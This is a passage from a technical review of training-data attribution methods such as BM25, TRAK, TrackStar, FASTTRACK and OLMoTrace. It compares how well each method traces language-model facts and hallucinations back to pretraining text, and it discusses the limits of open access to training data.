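Akyürek and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal, one of which is saturation. If a model already gives the right answer with high probability, its loss on that answer is close to zero, and so is the gradient. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to that token. The factor is 0.8 when *p* is 0.2 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Taking the cosine rescales the whole gradient, so in an answer of several tokens, those the model already predicts confidently still contribute little to it.

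Testing only newly learned facts reduces saturation but does not eliminate it. The researchers counted a fact as unknown even if the right answer was the model's fourth choice, when a little more training might have been enough to make it the first choice. The model would then have learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the labelled sentences would have contributed only a small part. This may be why TracIn did better with checkpoints from pretraining, even though the researchers had chosen facts that the model appeared to learn later.

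The other explanation is word overlap. A LAMA query and the Wikipedia sentences that express the same fact usually contain the same names, which is ideal for BM25. In the invented dataset, BM25 finds no shared word between "entity-4" and "IV-entity", but mT5 can learn that they refer to the same thing.

The invented facts removed saturation and reduced word overlap at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Later work suggests that overlap matters by itself. When Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) reworded the FTRACE-TREX queries in *FASTTRACK*, the share for which BM25's top result was a true proponent fell from 83% to 62%. When Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in the training examples in *DATE-LM*, such as Microsoft with Google, the best gradient-based methods beat BM25. But real documents about a person normally contain the person's name, so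 matching names is a sensible way to look for them, and overlap is not just a flaw in the test.

A high score for BM25 does not show that it can trace what a model learned, because it would return the same sentences for a model that had never trained on them. FTRACE-TREX labels a sentence as a proponent because it expresses the fact. The label is evidence that the sentence supports the fact, but its influence on the model is an assumption, which the next major study tested.

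### TRAK and the removal test

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method related to influence functions that needs less computation. The method treats a neural network near its final parameters as if it were a simple linear model, a kind of model for which good influence estimates already existed. It compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers to make the calculation manageable. It also averages the results over several models trained on random parts of the data, which reduces the effect of chance differences between training runs.

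The team tested TRAK on FTRACE-TREX with a smaller mT5 model of 300 million parameters. TRAK's MRR was 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. This TracIn score is far below the one Akyürek and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different models, so their figures are not comparable.

Park and colleagues then checked whether the examples each method picked had taught the model. They chose 50 queries that the model answered correctly after further training, removed a group of training texts, and repeated the training without them. They averaged the results over eight models.

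| Texts removed before retraining | Fall in accuracy on the queries |
|---|---|
| Those TRAK ranked highest | 34% |
| Those BM25 ranked highest | 10% |
| Those labelled as true proponents | 12% |

The model still gave most of the right answers after it was retrained without any of the labelled texts. If those texts had been its only source for these facts, removing them should have done the most damage.

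Park and colleagues suggest several reasons, including mistakes in the labels. The model may combine facts. For example, it could learn from one sentence that the largest pyramid is in Giza and from another that Giza is in Egypt, although neither states which country the pyramid is in. It may also pick up patterns of language. A sentence explaining that people from Bulgaria are Bulgarian could help a model work out that people from Korea are Korean, even though it doesn't support that answer.

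They conclude that TRAK's low MRR is due to a flaw in the dataset, not the method. The removal test partly supports them, since TRAK found texts that affected the model more than the labelled ones did. But about two-thirds of the answers also survived the removal of TRAK's choices, so the method had not found everything the model relied on. The size of the effect also depends on the loss used to compute the gradients. When Yu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, removing the texts chosen by the original TRAK cut accuracy by at most 8%, while removing those chosen after they changed the loss cut it by 40%.

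### FASTTRACK

Chen and colleagues built FASTTRACK, a system that searches the training text for examples that support a given statement. It first sorts the training examples into groups with similar meanings, and GPT-4 gives each group a few keywords. To trace a statement, the system finds the groups whose keywords match it, and GPT-4 then reads the examples in those groups and picks out the ones that support it.

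The researchers tested FASTTRACK on 100 queries from FTRACE-TREX and a fixed collection of 10,000 examples. They scored each method on precision and recall combined, counting the true proponents as the correct results. FASTTRACK scored 0.72, BM25 0.40 and TracIn 0.02. FASTTRACK's score is 80% higher than BM25's, although the researchers claim an improvement of more than 100% in the paper's abstract. FASTTRACK was also 33 times faster than TracIn.

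FASTTRACK's main advantage is that it can reject an example that covers the right subject but doesn't support the claim. For the claim that a company's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month, BM25's second result was a sentence that shared most of the query's words but gave the figure as over 95 million, which doesn't establish the claim. On VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions that often contradict each other, FASTTRACK scored 0.91 and BM25 scored 0.55.

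Some of the system's mistakes came from GPT-4. For a query about the President of the Executive Yuan, GPT-4 rejected a sentence about the Premier of Taiwan because it failed to match the two titles, which refer to the same office. Other mistakes came from the keywords, because the system skips any group whose keywords don't match the query.

Like BM25, FASTTRACK doesn't use the model whose statement it traces. It can therefore show a developer that the training text contained an outdated figure, but not that the model's answer came from there. It is also of limited use for false statements that appear in no training document, such as ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. A search for support should find nothing, but an influence method might still identify the texts that made the model likely to produce the story.

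## Tracing facts through a whole pretraining corpus

Language models learn most of their facts in pretraining. Early fact-tracing tests ranked a few hundred candidate texts for each fact, but a pretraining corpus contains hundreds of millions of web pages. For a page that gives a composer's birthplace, many other pages mention the same composer, the same city or someone with a similar name.

### TrackStar

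In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens, and searched the whole collection. Their method, TrackStar, compares the gradient of each passage with the gradient of a query, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA".

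TrackStar corrects each gradient before comparing it:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt V},\qquad \text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}.$$

- *V* holds the typical squared size of the gradient for each parameter. Dividing by its square root stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the score.
- *P* is a random projection. It compresses billions of numbers into 65,536 while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients.
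- *R* approximates the Hessian from influence functions. The researchers estimated it partly from the queries, so it gives less weight to anything the queries share, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
- The score is the cosine of the two corrected gradients, which stops long passages from dominating.

The team computed each passage's compressed gradient once and reused it for every query. The compressed gradients still took up 87 terabytes.

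### Influence and support in the same corpus

Chang and colleagues scored the search results for 5,415 facts on support and influence. They measured support by having a second model judge whether each passage stated the fact. To measure influence, they used a "tail-patch" test, giving the finished model one more training step on a single retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose. The table gives the average rise for the top ten passages, in percentage points.

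| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages affected the model about two and a half times as much. The team found the same pattern in a smaller search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Training on the sentences labelled as stating a fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

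The Wikipedia search also showed that small tests can be misleading. TRAK, the influence method that had done well in a removal test, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 with about 300 distractors per fact, but only 0.001 when the search covered all 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the loss TRAK uses and to its not dividing by the gradients' lengths.

TrackStar found more supporting sentences as the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as each model was trained on more text. Larger models may therefore learn facts more directly from texts that state them. The gap had not closed at 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

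The tail-patch test favours gradient methods, because gradient similarity predicts the effect of one more training step. The test also measures what a passage would teach the finished model, which may differ from what the passage taught it during pretraining. If the model has already learned a fact thoroughly from a passage, another step on that passage may change very little. Only retraining without the passage would show what it contributed during pretraining, and that would take too much compute for a model of this size.

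TrackStar's advantage may also depend on the kind of text it traces. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, traced whole sentences written by a small model they had trained on Wikipedia summaries. One training step on BM25's top ten texts changed a sentence's likelihood by 57% on average, compared with 8.9% for TrackStar's top ten and 8.8% for ten random texts. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers left out the part of *R* that depends on the queries and counted changes in either direction.

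To trace a generated sentence to training texts, DABGO trains one copy of the model slightly towards the sentence and another slightly away from it, then looks for the texts whose losses differ most between the two copies. The ten texts it ranked highest changed the likelihood by 78%.

Different kinds of tracing method generally pick out different texts. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately with each other, but methods that used different kinds agreed little. A developer's choice of method therefore strongly affects which texts look responsible for an answer.

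### Influential texts that do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues read some of TrackStar's results to see what the influential passages contained. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the top ten stated the fact. About another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. Some of the passages that did not state the fact still hint at how the model may have reached its answer:

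- The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The model may have guessed the Ethiopian capital from the first name.
- The model correctly gave Dutch as the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema. The top passage did not mention his language, but it said that he was born in Amsterdam.
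- For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage said that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. It has nothing to do with Disney, but it has the same sentence pattern.

Other results were simply noise. For the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about games and comics.

### Retraining without a fact's sentences

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, one on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and the other on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested each model on facts such as (Warsaw, capital of, Poland), and counted a fact as supported if its two names appeared together at least ten times in the training text.

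For each supported fact that a model had learned, they removed every sentence containing both names. They also removed sentences containing only one of the names, unless that name had 30,000 or more mentions. They then trained a new model on the remaining text. Accuracy on supported facts fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% with Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% with Wikipedia.

The same approach had a much larger effect on some points of grammar. Words such as "anymore" normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Removing sentences that show this pattern cut accuracy on it from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

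The small overall falls are the net result of larger changes in both directions. The original Wikipedia model got about 660 supported facts right, and the retrained model got 261 of those wrong. But it also correctly answered roughly 160 questions that the original had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing a name can also remove a competing wrong answer. If "Warsaw" rarely appears in the training data, for instance, the model is less likely to choose it over Prague as the Czech capital. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because the team trained each model only once.

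The Wikipedia model therefore still got right about 60% of the facts it had gotten right before the removal. It may have relied on the remaining sentences about well-known names, or on general patterns such as which names belong to which country.

The researchers then took the facts that the retrained models had lost and tested whether influence methods could find the removed sentences among 5 million others. At most 35% of the top ten sentences contained both names from the fact for the Common Corpus model, and at most 26% for the Wikipedia model. These figures may overstate how many sentences support the fact, since a sentence can mention Warsaw and Poland without saying that Warsaw is the capital.

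For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences found by one method, K-FAC, contained only one of the names, and 19% contained both. Sentences with one name are far more common, and they can make that name a more likely answer in general. Another 4% to 9% stated the same relation about something else, such as the capital of a different country.

Many of the results were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing by the gradient's length, which stops long passages from dominating but can favour very short ones by giving a single name in them a lot of weight.

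These models had learned only about a fifth of the supported facts. The TrackStar results suggest that larger models may depend more on sentences that state a fact, so the percentages may not apply to the models people use.

### Repetition, look-alike texts and diluted scores

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, CATT, to find out why gradient methods miss texts that state a fact. They continued training a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and varied one property of the training text at a time. If *N* documents taught a fact, recall was the share of those documents in the method's top *N* results.

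Repetition made tracing harder. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the recall of EK-FAC, a refined version of K-FAC, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding documents that had the same format as the question but described other functions reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. Both repetition and similar documents are common in pretraining text, where many pages say that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and many more give other people's birthplaces in similar words.

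The cause was mostly dilution. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the usual methods average the scores of all its tokens. Suppose a 100-token document states a fact in three tokens that score 10 each, and its other tokens score 0. Its average is 0.3, so it ranks below a similar document that doesn't state the fact but in which every token scores 0.4. If the method averages only the three highest-scoring tokens in each document, the scores are 10 and 0.4, and the document that states the fact ranks first.

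Saturation makes this worse, because the factor 1 − *p* shrinks the gradient of any token to which the model already gives a high probability *p*. Yu and colleagues replaced the usual loss, −log *p*, with

$$-\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which removes the factor. In one test with look-alikes, the simplest gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Averaged over all the test conditions, the two changes together raised the recall of six methods by between 35 points (for TrackStar) and 72 points (for the simplest method).

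The improvement may be smaller on ordinary text. Every answer in CATT is a single token, and the model learned the facts in further training rather than pretraining. When the team repeated Park and colleagues' removal test on real Wikipedia sentences, changing the loss helped every method they tried, but keeping only the top tokens made a difference of at most six points. BM25 also did well throughout CATT, because the invented names were easy to match.

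### OLMoTrace and exact matches

Gradient methods are too slow for the trillions of tokens that recent models train on. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a much faster tool that looks for exact matches between a model's answer and its training text. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, offers it with its OLMo models. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

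1. Find the longest phrases in the answer that appear word for word in the training text. A phrase can't run past the end of a sentence or start in the middle of a word.
2. Keep the most distinctive phrases, which are long or contain rare words. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or about 23 for an answer of average length.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each phrase, chosen at random if there are more.
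4. Merge overlapping phrases, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the question and answer as the query, and use stronger colours for the more relevant ones.

The tool is fast because Ai2 has built an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and takes about 40 steps in a list of a trillion positions. The search took 4.5 seconds on average for answers of about 460 tokens.

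In one example, OLMo wrote that "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlighted the phrase and listed documents containing it. For most pretraining documents, a user can also see the address of the original web page and judge whether to trust it.

A match shows that the model's training text contained those words. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer or supports it. A page containing the sentence "It is a myth that Conti was born in Rome" would match the false statement "Conti was born in Rome" while contradicting it. A page that calls Florence "Conti's birthplace" supports the true statement "Conti was born in Florence" but might not match it. An answer can also be false even if every phrase in it matches a true document.

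Some matches have little to do with the question. When a reporter asked about Microsoft's 50th anniversary, one highlighted phrase in the answer led to a document about the Soviet Union, according to The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace*. GPT-4o rated the first document listed for each of 98 answers and found 63% of these documents relevant.

### Three origins of a false statement

A false statement may be copied from a training text or assembled from true texts, or it may have no identifiable origin. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) searched large collections of training text for the origins of several kinds of error.

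Models sometimes write programs that use nonexistent software packages. Ravichander and colleagues found many of these package names in the collections they searched, from 38% of the names for an OLMo model to 72% for Llama 3 70B. The original texts were often correct. For example, a programmer might have used the name for a file in their own project, or the package might have existed once. The model copied the name into a program where it did not apply.

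Outdated facts are similar, because the text was true when someone wrote it. Ai2's *knowledge cutoffs* warns that a model's knowledge of a subject can be older than its advertised cutoff date, so the model may repeat old facts as if they were current.

A falsehood copied from the training data is the easiest kind to trace. BM25 can find a page that states it, and OLMoTrace can find one that uses the same words. The developer can then correct or remove the page before training the next model. That may not fix the error, though, if other pages repeat the falsehood or the model would have produced it even without a source.

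A model may assemble a false statement from true texts. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, Ravichander and colleagues often found the right one in the text they searched. The model may have followed a stronger association instead. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes earlier work that explains hallucinations this way.

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar on 1,592 answers that their test had marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages TrackStar retrieved stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were true. For instance, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the answer key accepted only "comedian". For the other 71.5%, TrackStar found no passage that stated the answer, and most of its results were partial matches. But TrackStar misses many supporting passages, so a BM25 search might have found more copied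 errors.

One of the wrong answers shows how a true text can contribute to a false statement. When asked what language "Présent" is in, the model answered English instead of French. One of the passages that most influenced this answer was a web page that repeated the notice "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" over and over. The notice was probably true of that page, but it may have made "English" a more likely answer to any question about language.

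In such a case there is no false page to delete, so a developer would need another remedy, such as adding more text that states the correct fact.

**No identifiable origin.** Ravichander and colleagues also asked models about meetings between people whose lifetimes never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Three models invented at least 100 meetings each. In a sample of 100 from each model, the two names rarely appeared together in any document. A model's guess at a stranger's birthday may similarly have no identifiable source.

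Influence methods can mislead when a statement has no identifiable source, because they rank the training texts anyway. The top text for an invented birthday might be a page about birthdays that had only a tiny effect. The best evidence that a statement has no identifiable source is that searches find no text stating it and that removing the highest-ranked texts barely changes the model's answer.

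Gaps in the training text can also be a sign that an answer may be false. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that models were less likely, on average, to hallucinate when the question's word sequences were common in their training text. This tendency across many questions can't establish whether a particular answer is false.

An assembled statement differs only in degree from one with no identifiable origin. If removing a few dozen texts would change the answer, a developer can act on those texts, but a list of thousands that each contributed a little explains almost nothing. The table shows what each method could reveal.

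| Method | Copied from a text | Assembled from true texts | No identifiable origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | A page that states the falsehood | Pages on the subject, perhaps including the right fact | No page that states it |
| OLMoTrace | The page, if the wording is the same | True sources of separate phrases | Matches for common phrases only |
| TrackStar and similar methods | Possibly the page, though they often miss it | Texts that favoured the wrong answer | A ranked list in which no text matters much |
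| Retraining without chosen texts | Whether those pages mattered | Whether those texts mattered together | Little change, whichever texts are removed |

A developer could start with word searches, which take little compute, use an influence method if the searches find nothing, and then retrain a small model to test the most likely explanation. The explanation might still be wrong for the full-size model, because influence changes with model size.

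### Access to training data

All of these methods need the training text, which most developers do not publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) found that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the index added companies and made several criteria stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

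When a developer publishes a model's parameters but not its training text, researchers can compute the gradient of a false answer but have no training texts to compare it with. Ravichander and colleagues had the training text only for OLMo. For the Llama and GPT models, they searched public collections that the developers might have used. The 72% for Llama 3 70B therefore shows that the invented names were on the web, but only suggests that the model learned them there.

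OLMo is an exception because its developers release the full training data along with the model (Willison, 2025, *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*). Researchers can check whether a given text was in that data. Nobody outside OpenAI can trace ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen in this way. Outsiders can search the web for a source, but a page they find may not have been in the training data, and a page that was may have since disappeared.

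Publishing training text also carries risks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make copyrighted material and personal information easier to find. They note that any company could run the tool on its own models, because it needs only access to the training data. A company could show users the matching extracts without releasing the whole collection, but users would have to trust that the search covered all of it.
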